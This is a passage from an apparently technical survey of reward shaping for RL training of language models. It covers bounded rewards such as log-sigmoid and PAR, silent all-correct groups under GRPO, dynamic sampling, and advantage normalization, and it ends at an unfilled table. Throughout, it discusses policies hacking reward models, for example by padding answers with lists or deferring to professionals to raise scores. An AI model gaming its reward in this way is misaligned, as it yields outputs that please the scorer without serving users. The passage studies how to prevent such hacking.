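Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on the language model Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, which means light tails. Starling's scores were ambiguous on random tokens but looked roughly normal on 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, which is a more realistic reference model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the mean reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

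So the catastrophic case is more a possibility for future rewards than a description of these two. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured also remains unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, as in the Caribbean example.

A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail, which rules out the catastrophe, but the bound has to apply to each response. If training instead bounds only the average reward, by maximizing σ(mean reward) minus the KL penalty, rare enormous scores still count in full toward the average. Once the average reaches the flat part of the sigmoid, the policy can gain only by reducing its KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues conclude that every near-optimal policy is then almost no better in true quality than the reference model.

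### The log-sigmoid and weak responses

Wang and colleagues arrived at a ceiling from a different starting point, by asking what a reward should be if the aim is to produce good responses. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the trained policy to sample from the reference model's outputs given that the output is good. Under the closed-form optimum, this happens when the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good. With Bradley-Terry scores, that is

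u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference response. The transformed reward has a ceiling of 0 and no floor. Far below the reference it rises one point for each point of raw score, and far above it is almost flat.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, the policy favours the better one by an extra factor of 10. After the transformation, the factor is 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the responses if the reference was already good, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The transformation shifts training towards prompts that the policy still answers badly, where a point of raw score makes a large difference to the chance of a good answer.

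This only works if r_ref suits the prompt. If r_ref is too low, the reward saturates while responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has no effect. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that".

They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on human preference data from Anthropic, at many strengths of the KL penalty. A larger reward model not used in training rated the transformed runs higher at every KL divergence, as did a separate AI judge. The transformed runs also less often raised their raw score by formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a professional. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, since subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change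 the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref did worse than using raw scores.

The transformation also changes how scores combine. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 99% and 45% of the time. Their raw scores have the same sum. With transformed scores and β = 1, the first response is favored by a factor of 1.8, because an excellent score on one quality can no longer make up for a poor score on the other.

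### A sigmoid as the reward

The most direct comparison of rewards with and without an upper limit comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper they revised in 2026. Their method, Preference as Reward or PAR, drops the logarithm:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a response beats one from the starting model, so it lies between 0 and 1. The default setup averages this probability over ten responses from the starting model, though using one worked about as well.

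The policy starts as the reference model, so r − r_ref begins near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) for the sigmoid, 1 − σ(z) for the log-sigmoid, and 1 everywhere for a raw score.

| Score above reference | Sigmoid | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
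| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

An extra point of raw score adds almost 40 times less reward at 5 than at zero. In effect, PAR deliberately saturates the reward at scores the team considers unreliable. They found that the predicted preference matched an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, and less well above that. Where the prediction is 0.8, the sigmoid still has a slope of 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum, so PAR slows the policy down in the unreliable region but doesn't keep it out.

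The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and about 33,000 examples from a public preference dataset. Fu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses. They then trained a reward model, which gave the preferred response the higher score in about 70% of test pairs. Finally, they ran PPO with different versions of that score as the reward.

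Two simpler tests kept the raw score but limited how far the policy could optimize it. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate against the starting model. Capping the raw score at a fixed value, such as 5, had a similar effect, and a lower cap helped more, so even a crude cap can reduce reward hacking.

They ran each method for one pass through the data in the main comparison, then tested the final model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares two models' answers to a set of instructions. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, and the starting model scores 50 by definition. On MT-Bench, the judge grades conversations out of 10. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the raw scores.

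| Reward given to PPO | Upper limit | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Raw score r | None | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Mean-std, (r − μ)/s | None | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Clip, r cut to μ ± s | μ + s, which moves | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0 | 47.6 | 4.8 |
| Min-max, rescaled to the range seen so far | 1 | 67.0 | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 1 | 70.8 | 5.1 |

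The model trained on the raw score lost to its own starting point almost every time. With the sigmoid method, PAR, it won 70.8% of the time. Averaging the weights of five reward models, without any ceiling, reached 60.7%, so an upper limit isn't the only remedy. During a second pass of training, the win rates for min-max and the averaged reward model declined, while PAR's stayed high.

The table exaggerates the difference because it compares models at a fixed time. The run with raw scores had better checkpoints before it collapsed, and Fu and colleagues say that PAR has only a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. PAR mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so developers are less likely to stop training too late. The reward curve also flattens during this period, which they can use as a signal to stop.

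### Why clipping failed

Clipping put an upper limit on the reward and still scored 0.0. Fu and colleagues don't test why, but one possible reason is that the limit, μ + s, moves with μ, which follows the policy's recent scores. Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the limit is 2. If the policy learns to score 8 on average with the same spread, the limit rises to 10. The slope below the limit stays at 1, so a response that scores 10 earns two points more than an average one, just as a response that scored 2 did at the start. Under the sigmoid, whose reference stays fixed, raising the score from 8 to 10 adds only 0.0003 to the reward.

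This inference also fits the failure of mean-std rescaling, which likewise recentres on recent scores. Min-max rescaling also uses moving statistics, but it performed well. One difference is that it uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far. As the policy reaches new highs, the range widens and each raw point adds less to the rescaled reward, so the reward weakens relative to the KL penalty.

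A fixed ceiling is not enough to prevent reward hacking either. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, 1/(1 + e^(−3(z − 3))), which has the same limits of 0 and 1. Its slope at zero is only 0.0004, so the policy learned slowly at first. The reward then rose sharply and saturated, and the policy began to hack it. The shape of the curve below the ceiling evidently also matters.

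The log-sigmoid's weak result is harder to explain, since the function is as flat as the sigmoid at high scores. But it has no floor, so very poor responses can produce large negative rewards. Its reference is also the 85th percentile, while PAR uses ordinary samples. Fu and colleagues used a single KL coefficient, 0.005, where Wang and colleagues tried many, so the 47.6% may be due as much to that setting as to the transformation.

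The low coefficient also shows that the factor exp(1/β) cannot explain PAR's success, because at β = 0.005 the factor is about 10^87, which allows almost anything. The sigmoid reduces the value of each additional point as the score rises above the reference. Under the penalized objective, one more point of raw score offsets 1/0.005, or 200, units of KL divergence. With the sigmoid, going from 0 to 1 offsets 46 units, and going from 5 to 6 offsets 0.8. A policy that already scores far above the reference therefore gains almost nothing by moving further from it to raise its score.

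### A smaller benefit under GRPO

Fu and colleagues next compared PAR with raw scores on another preference dataset, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Under PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking on three of the models, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. PAR kept all three stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base, both versions improved gradually and PAR made little difference. An AI model, GPT-5-nano, judged the comparisons. Two of the researchers also rated 200 of them and agreed with it about 75% of the time.

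PAR's lead over raw scores mostly disappeared under GRPO. Gemma2-2B was stable with either reward. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores, while with PAR it also fell but ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 0.84 compared with 0.81 for PAR.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict rewards. GRPO has no critic. The critic learns by squared error, so very large rewards cause very large errors. Its poor predictions make the advantages unreliable and the policy's updates too aggressive. In their PPO runs, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. This measurement is better evidence than their proof that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, that bound is a million, whereas a reward between 0 and 1 that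 arrives once per response has a variance of at most 0.25.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation offers another possible explanation, which the experiments don't test. Take a group of five responses that score 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 points above the reference:

| Score above reference | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid reward | 0.9933 | 0.9959 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 | 0.9991 |
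| GRPO advantage from raw scores | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| GRPO advantage from sigmoid rewards | −1.71 | −0.45 | +0.32 | +0.78 | +1.07 |

The sigmoid compresses the five rewards into a range of 0.006, and the division restores them to the size they would have had without the sigmoid. The only remaining effect comes from the sigmoid's curvature, which gives the best response somewhat less credit and the worst a heavier penalty. The team's PPO code also normalizes advantages, but only after the KL penalty has been included in the reward, so a squashed reward stays small relative to that penalty. In their GRPO code, the KL penalty is a separate term that isn't divided, so the division restores the reward to its full size relative to the penalty.

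The two explanations are compatible. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the collapses that large rewards cause under PPO, which fits the stable runs with raw scores. The division would explain why the sigmoid did so little to stop the decline on Llama3.1-8B. Running GRPO with PAR but without the division would help separate the two explanations.

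## Maths problems marked right or wrong: groups in which every answer is correct

When a maths problem has a known answer, a checker can replace the reward model, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It also works for code, where the checker runs tests.

Answers must be easy to compare, so Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the problems for *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and its university partners, to make every answer an integer. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new problem gives its form as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. Their checker gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0, but GRPO's advantages are the same either way because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove any shift or change of scale.

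A policy's scores from a learned reward model rise gradually, but a checker gives each right answer the maximum reward and each wrong answer the minimum. How saturated a problem is therefore depends only on how many of its rollouts are right.

### The size of an update

Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group are right. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k))/G

GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of (1 − k/G)/s, which equals (G − k)/(Gs), and each wrong answer an advantage of −k/(Gs). Let R be the average of ∇log π(y) over the right answers and W the average over the wrong ones. The update for the prompt is the average over the group of advantage times gradient:

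(1/G) · [ k · (G − k)/(Gs) · R − (G − k) · k/(Gs) · W ] = k(G − k)/(G²s) · (R − W)

Since k(G − k)/G² is s², the right-hand side is s · (R − W), the standard deviation times the contrast. Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact at the first update after sampling, and leaves out the KL penalty and GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability may move.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Multiplier s |
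|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | | 0 |

The multiplier falls by a third as the number of right answers in a group of eight rises from four to seven, and it falls to zero when all eight are right. Near the ceiling, the average signal from a problem therefore depends mainly on how often a group contains at least one wrong answer.

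### How often a group is silent

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The group is silent, with every advantage at zero, with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of a right answer, p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
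| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At all of these success rates except 0.5, nearly all silent groups contain only correct answers. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the policy solves 5% of the time is silent 66% of the time at G = 8, just like one it solves 95% of the time, but the answers in those groups are all wrong. GRPO treats the two cases identically, although the policy has little left to learn from the problem it usually solves and may have a great deal to learn from the other.

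Larger groups are more likely to include a rare failure. Bay and Yearick compare the average multiplier at a given group size with its limit for very large groups, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. With eight rollouts, the average is 93% of the limit at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.95. Reaching 95% of the limit takes 11 rollouts at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.9 and 69 at p = 0.95. The group size needed is roughly 1/(8ε·p(1 − p)), where ε is the acceptable shortfall. For a 5% shortfall at p = 0.99, this formula gives about 250 rollouts, but it underestimates the number needed near the ceiling. Even with that many rollouts the update would be small, because the limit at p = 0.99 is only 0.1, a fifth of its value at p = 0.5.

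### Measured rates

Real problem sets contain many problems that a model gets right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had answered 64 times each. At G = 8, the formula predicted that 44% of groups would be silent, and drawing groups of eight from the recorded answers gave 43%. At G = 64 the figure was still 17%. The model got 7.2% of the problems right every time and 4.0% wrong every time, so any group drawn from its recorded answers to one of those problems is silent.

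Those figures describe a fixed model. During training, all-wrong groups turn into mixed ones and mixed groups turn into all-correct ones, so the silent share can move in either direction. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with groups of eight. The silent share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. The paper does not separate all-correct from all-wrong groups, but the DAPO team tracked the all-correct share in their own run, and it kept rising. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained a model to carry out household tasks in a text game, and the silent share averaged 42% and drifted downwards. Most of the early silent groups were failures, and training turned some of them into mixed groups.

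The balance between all-wrong and all-correct groups also depends on the model. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counted both over the first 200 steps for three sizes of Qwen3. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, about 61% of groups were all wrong and 5% were all correct. The two larger models had more mixed groups, 44% to 49%, and a larger share of their remaining groups were all correct.

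A high silent share can therefore mean that a model has finished learning or that it is stuck, and one experiment shows both at once. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Progress largely stopped within 150 steps, and the share of training puzzles with mixed groups fell to zero. On test puzzles, the final model was right 31.8% of the time with one attempt, and its chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts was also 31.8%. It solved about a third of the puzzles practically every time and never solved the rest, so hardly any group could be mixed.

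Across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* found that a higher share of batches with ineffective gradients strongly predicted stagnation and worse final performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) counted only groups in which every answer was wrong, and their share had a correlation of −0.86 with performance. Neither correlation shows that groups without a gradient cause poor results, because a weaker model also gets more groups entirely wrong.

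### What silent groups cost

The first problem is wasted time. In the experiments in *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), sampling took about half of each training step. If 60% of groups yield no reward gradient and take as long to sample as the others, about 30% of the step is spent sampling them.

Groups that contribute no gradient also shrink the effective batch. If 60% of 512 prompts produce such groups, only about 205 prompts contribute. If the loss is averaged over all 512, the zeros also make the update smaller. The Adam optimizer largely compensates for the smaller size, but not for the noise, which is about 1.6 times as large relative to the signal as it would be if all 512 prompts contributed.

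With few prompts, the learning signal can disappear. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO, with a safety checker as the scorer, produced no learning when first run on 30 prompts, each used about 80 times, but did when run on 1,000. All eight answers to a harmful request can easily be refusals that earn 1, and such a group gives no learning signal. The paper offers these groups as the likely explanation, but nobody recorded how many there were.

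A model can reach the reward ceiling before reinforcement learning begins. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to name the smallest set of facts that forces an access-control decision, which a program can verify exactly. After supervised training, their best version was right 92% of the time. Because it was at the reward ceiling and its groups had no variance to learn from, they ran reinforcement learning on a weaker version that was right 53% of the time. They used groups of four, and at a 92% success rate, at least 72% of such groups are all correct.

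A group whose answers all earn the same reward can still change the policy if the run has a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems on which 512 rollouts had all earned the same reward, and found that the penalty dominated the update on these problems. A bonus for entropy, meaning variety in the policy's choice of tokens, also acts on such groups, where the reward does not counteract it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) excluded these groups from both the penalty and the bonus, which reduced a runaway growth in entropy on hard problems but did not stop it.

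### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

DAPO has no KL penalty, so its silent groups would contribute nothing at all. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, replaces them before each update:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample G rollouts for each from the current policy.
2. Check the answers.
3. Discard every group that is all right or all wrong, and put the mixed groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer groups than a full training batch, go back to step 1.
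5. Compute the advantages and update the policy.

DAPO used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If the answers were all right or all wrong in 60% of groups, there would be about 205 mixed groups after one round, 410 after two and 614 after three. Filling a batch of 512 mixed groups would therefore take three rounds and 24,576 rollouts instead of 8,192. The number of rounds rises as the model gets more problems right in every rollout.

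They tested the recipe on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, adding one change at a time. The score is the percentage of right answers on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + allow larger increases in a token's probability | 38 |
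| + penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + weight every token equally | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points. It was added last, on top of the other four changes, so the gain might have been larger or smaller without them.

The extra sampling hardly lengthened the run, because the few longest outputs determine most of the sampling time in a system that waits for every rollout to finish, and because the model reached the same score in fewer steps. But dynamic sampling can require many more rollouts. When Le and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of updates, it needed 2.45 times as many rollouts as GRPO for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 5.29 times as many for one with 8 billion on harder problems. When they instead limited the larger model to about 1.5 times GRPO's rollouts, dynamic sampling completed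 32 updates, while GRPO completed 1,056. The larger model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling a batch took about 50 times as much sampling. This extra sampling was needed because of groups in which every answer was wrong, not because of saturation.

Dynamic sampling doesn't always improve accuracy either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight answers, it raised the training objective but not accuracy. The paper suggests this is because filtering may remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. That can't happen in the procedure above, which keeps or discards whole groups, so either the paper's implementation differed or something else caused the result.

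Filtering also changes what the policy trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, the groups for hard and nearly solved problems are mostly discarded, which tilts training towards problems of medium difficulty. In a run with several kinds of task, the filter also changes their proportions. Suppose half the prompts are maths and half ask for structured data, and 60% of the maths groups are mixed but only 20% of the structured-data groups are. After filtering, maths makes up 75% of the training batch. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a multilingual model with this kind of filtering and could not afterwards reconstruct the mixture it had trained on, because their logs did not identify the discarded groups.

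Checker errors add another distortion. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers a checker that gives the wrong verdict at random 5% of the time. A group of eight correct answers then has a 34% chance of containing at least one false verdict. If there is exactly one, the answer wrongly marked gets an advantage of about −2.5 and the other seven get about +0.35. On problems the policy always solves, dynamic sampling would discard the 66% of groups without an error and train on the rest. Groups with errors could make up a growing share of the training batch as a run approaches the ceiling, and they would be more common with larger groups.

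### Predicting silent groups before sampling

Dynamic sampling generates a full group of answers before discarding it for being uniform, meaning all correct or all wrong. Later methods try to estimate a problem's success rate first and generate rollouts only where a mixed group is likely. GRESO, the best known of them, uses the problem's past results and skips, with some randomness, prompts whose recent groups were uniform. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, it cut the rollouts needed from 2.45 to 1.58 times GRPO's for the smaller model, and from 5.29 to 3.99 times for the larger. Past results are useful evidence because many prompts stay solved or unsolved for a whole run, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) notes.

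Other methods predict how difficult a prompt will be. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) scores candidate prompts with an estimator that learns during the run, and keeps those with a middling predicted success rate. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) does much the same with a small separate model, and for graded rewards it chooses prompts with a high predicted variance. *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates difficulty without rollouts, for use at the start of a run, when there is no history.

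Another method, from *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), samples a small pilot group of rollouts and generates the rest of the group only if the pilot's success rate falls within a set range. The range is set to keep hard problems with a rare success, whose success rates are rising towards 50%, and to drop nearly solved ones more readily, because their rates have already passed 50%.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) provides evidence for that imbalance. The study's filter kept the prompts whose predicted success rates were nearest to 50%. It raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in all twelve settings. Accuracy rose significantly in four of the five settings where the candidate prompts had an average predicted success rate below 50%, and in none of the seven where the average was above. Replacing all-wrong groups therefore helped, while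 replacing groups that were too easy produced mixed groups without significantly improving accuracy. If this holds more widely, filtering helps least in the runs that are closest to saturation.

According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), earlier comparisons between these methods did not vary the number of prompts against the number of rollouts per prompt or tune the learning rate for each combination, and both choices can change which method looks better.

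### Solved problems that the policy gets wrong later

An all-correct group gives GRPO no reward gradient, so discarding it loses none. Removing the problem from the training set also loses any gradient from later groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) recommends permanently dropping any prompt once its pass rate reaches 0.9, and *ReNCE* (2026) drops prompts above 0.8. At a true success rate of 0.9, 57% of groups of eight are still mixed in this way, and at 0.8, 83% are. *MiMo* (2025) found that removing only problems with a perfect pass rate made the language model's updates much less stable. It instead moved those problems to a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%.

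A policy can lose the ability to solve a problem because all problems share its parameters, so an update that helps with one can harm another. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed problems on which every rollout had once been right. Of 1,275 reviews, 269 (21%) produced both right and wrong answers. Some of this must be chance, because a problem with a constant success rate of 97% usually gives an all-correct group of eight but gives a mixed one 22% of the time, even without forgetting. In a more convincing test, they started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell behind.

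Average accuracy can hide such losses. Shen and colleagues express the change in accuracy as attained gain minus unrecovered loss. Attained gain is the rise from each problem's starting success rate to the best rate it has reached so far, and unrecovered loss is the drop from that best rate to the current one. After GRPO training on maths, a model with 8 billion parameters had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, so its average accuracy rose by about 11 points.

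Filtering out all-correct groups causes only part of the forgetting, so keeping them in the batch would not be enough to prevent it. Shen and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers from a reinforcement learning run. The models forgot more when they saw the answers in the order the run had produced them than when they saw the same answers in random order. Forgetting was similar when the data included the all-correct groups.

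Filtering can leave the loss undetected. Under dynamic sampling, a solved problem that comes up again still gets a full set of rollouts, and if the policy now fails on some of them, the group is mixed and stays in the batch. A method that skips the problem before sampling, or has deleted it, generates no rollouts that could show those failures. This objection therefore applies most strongly to the methods that save the most rollouts on solved problems. It also applies to DAPO when a run goes through its data only once, because the run never returns to a solved problem. When Qin and colleagues added a queue that brought solved problems back for review, DAPO's average score on eight tests of reasoning about images rose by 3.44 points.

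## Dividing by the spread of scores when the spread is small

Suppose a judge scores four summaries of one report 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, and four summaries of another report 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The best summary scores 0.01 above its group's average in the first case and 0.3 above it in the second. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.0071 for the first group and 0.21 for the second, so both groups get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A gap that may only reflect the judge's inconsistency therefore moves the policy as strongly as the gap between a poor summary and a good one.

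Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 only lowers the scaled gap from 1.41 to 1.39. DreamerV3's rule of never dividing by less than 1 would have left the gap at 0.01.

Dividing by the spread changes how much a group counts compared with the other groups in the batch, but not which rollouts within the group the update favours.

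Right-or-wrong marks are less exposed to this problem because they can't be close together without being equal. With seven of eight answers right, the division multiplies every advantage by about three, taking the failure's from −0.875 to −2.65 and each success's from 0.125 to 0.38. No group of eight with both right and wrong answers has a smaller standard deviation, so this is the maximum factor for that size. An evenly split group gets a factor of two, so the division scales one mixed group's advantages by at most about 1.5 times as much as another's. For G rollouts, the maximum factor is G/√(G − 1), which is about 4 for 16 rollouts and 8 for 64. In the group of summaries that scored 0.97 to 0.99, the factor was 141, and it grows without limit as scores get closer together.

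### What GRPO and Dr. GRPO maximize

Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the group's mean. It also drops an unrelated correction for answer length.

For right-or-wrong marks, the two methods maximize different things. Let p be the policy's chance of solving a problem. The expected update without the division points along ∇p, apart from a constant factor, so Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate. In very large groups the standard deviation settles at √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO's update becomes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of a different function, because

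d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a curve that is steep at both ends and flattest in the middle. Going from 0% to 10% on a problem, or from 90% to 100%, counts 3.2 times as much as going from 50% to 60%. In Dr. GRPO, all three improvements count equally.

Under both methods, the update still shrinks as the average reward approaches its ceiling. The last column below is GRPO's multiplier divided by Dr. GRPO's, which equals the extra weight 1/√(p(1 − p)).

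| Success rate p | GRPO multiplier, √(p(1 − p)) | Dr. GRPO multiplier, p(1 − p) | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0099 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.0010 | 32 |

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of this division on Big-Math, using the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulation with eight rollouts per group, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, because the rollouts for these problems often all get the same score and so contribute no gradient.

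The same simulation treated each of 6,000 problems as a separate success-or-failure choice. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may be due to update size, since GRPO's updates are more than twice as large at the same learning rate.

### How fast the failure rate falls

The extra weight on nearly solved problems should help a policy eliminate its last failures. The simplest model for calculating how much it helps is a single success-or-failure choice. One parameter θ sets the success rate p = σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid function, and the failure rate is q = 1 − p. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. These differ by exactly 1, so the update equals the average multiplier. Time t is the number of updates times the learning rate.

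A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is about q near the ceiling. Without the division, θ itself rises at the rate p(1 − p), again about q. The failure rate therefore falls at the rate

dq/dt ≈ −q · q = −q², which gives q ≈ 1/t

With the division and very large groups, θ rises at the rate √(p(1 − p)), or about √q. Then

dq/dt ≈ −q · √q = −q^(3/2), which gives q ≈ 4/t²

In theory, cutting the failure rate to a hundredth of its value requires training for 100 times as long without dividing by the spread of scores, but only 10 times as long with the division.

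Most of this benefit disappears at the group sizes used in practice. Once the failure rate q is much smaller than 1/G, nearly every group has either no failures or exactly one. The probability of one failure is about Gq, and the multiplier for such a group is √(G − 1)/G regardless of q. The average update is the product of the two, √(G − 1) · q. This is proportional to q, as it was without the division, so the failure rate again falls like 1/t. For G = 8, the update is about 2.65q, roughly three times Dr. GRPO's (7/8)q.

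The table gives the time needed under each rule, calculated from the expected updates.

| Failure rate falls from | No division, G = 8 | Division, G = 8 | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 108 | 37 | 14 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 1,030 | 340 | 43 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 10,300 | 3,400 | 137 |

At G = 8, GRPO near the ceiling behaves like Dr. GRPO with three times the learning rate. But GRPO's updates are also about 2.1 times as large as Dr. GRPO's on a problem solved half the time, so the division speeds up learning on a nearly solved problem by a factor of only about 1.4 relative to that one. The difference between a failure rate of 1% and one of 0.01% shows up only in how often a group of eight contains a failure, which no divisor computed from a single group can measure.

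The calculation simplifies a language model to a single choice with its own parameter, and it ignores noise and the effect of one problem's updates on another. It still suggests that experiments with small groups and exact checkers should not show a very large difference.

### The case for dividing

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the division based on curvature, which measures how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard safe step size is one divided by the curvature.

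For a simplified kind of policy, the curvature of a problem's success rate p is provably at most a constant times p(1 − p). The curvature is therefore small when a problem is nearly solved or nearly hopeless, and the policy can safely take longer steps on it. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the steps on these problems, so on this view the extra weight they receive is a sensible step size and not a bias.

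They also prove a guarantee on how quickly training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. The guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for the undivided method by a factor of

C = 2.5 × (average standard deviation over problems and steps)

whenever C is below 1, meaning an average standard deviation below 0.4. Solved problems contribute almost nothing to that average, so saturation makes the condition easier to meet. In their runs C ended between 0.28 and 0.47. But it was already below 1 in the first 100 steps, when dividing made no visible difference, so the condition does not predict when a benefit will appear. The proof also compares two guarantees, not two actual speeds. It assumes exact gradients and problems whose gradients do not interfere. The second assumption was roughly true early in training and became less so.

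The experiments are more persuasive. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, with groups of eight and three random seeds. All methods subtracted the group's mean and used the learning rate that worked best without dividing by the spread.

| Final accuracy (%) | GSM8K, easy part | GSM8K, hard part | MATH level 2 |
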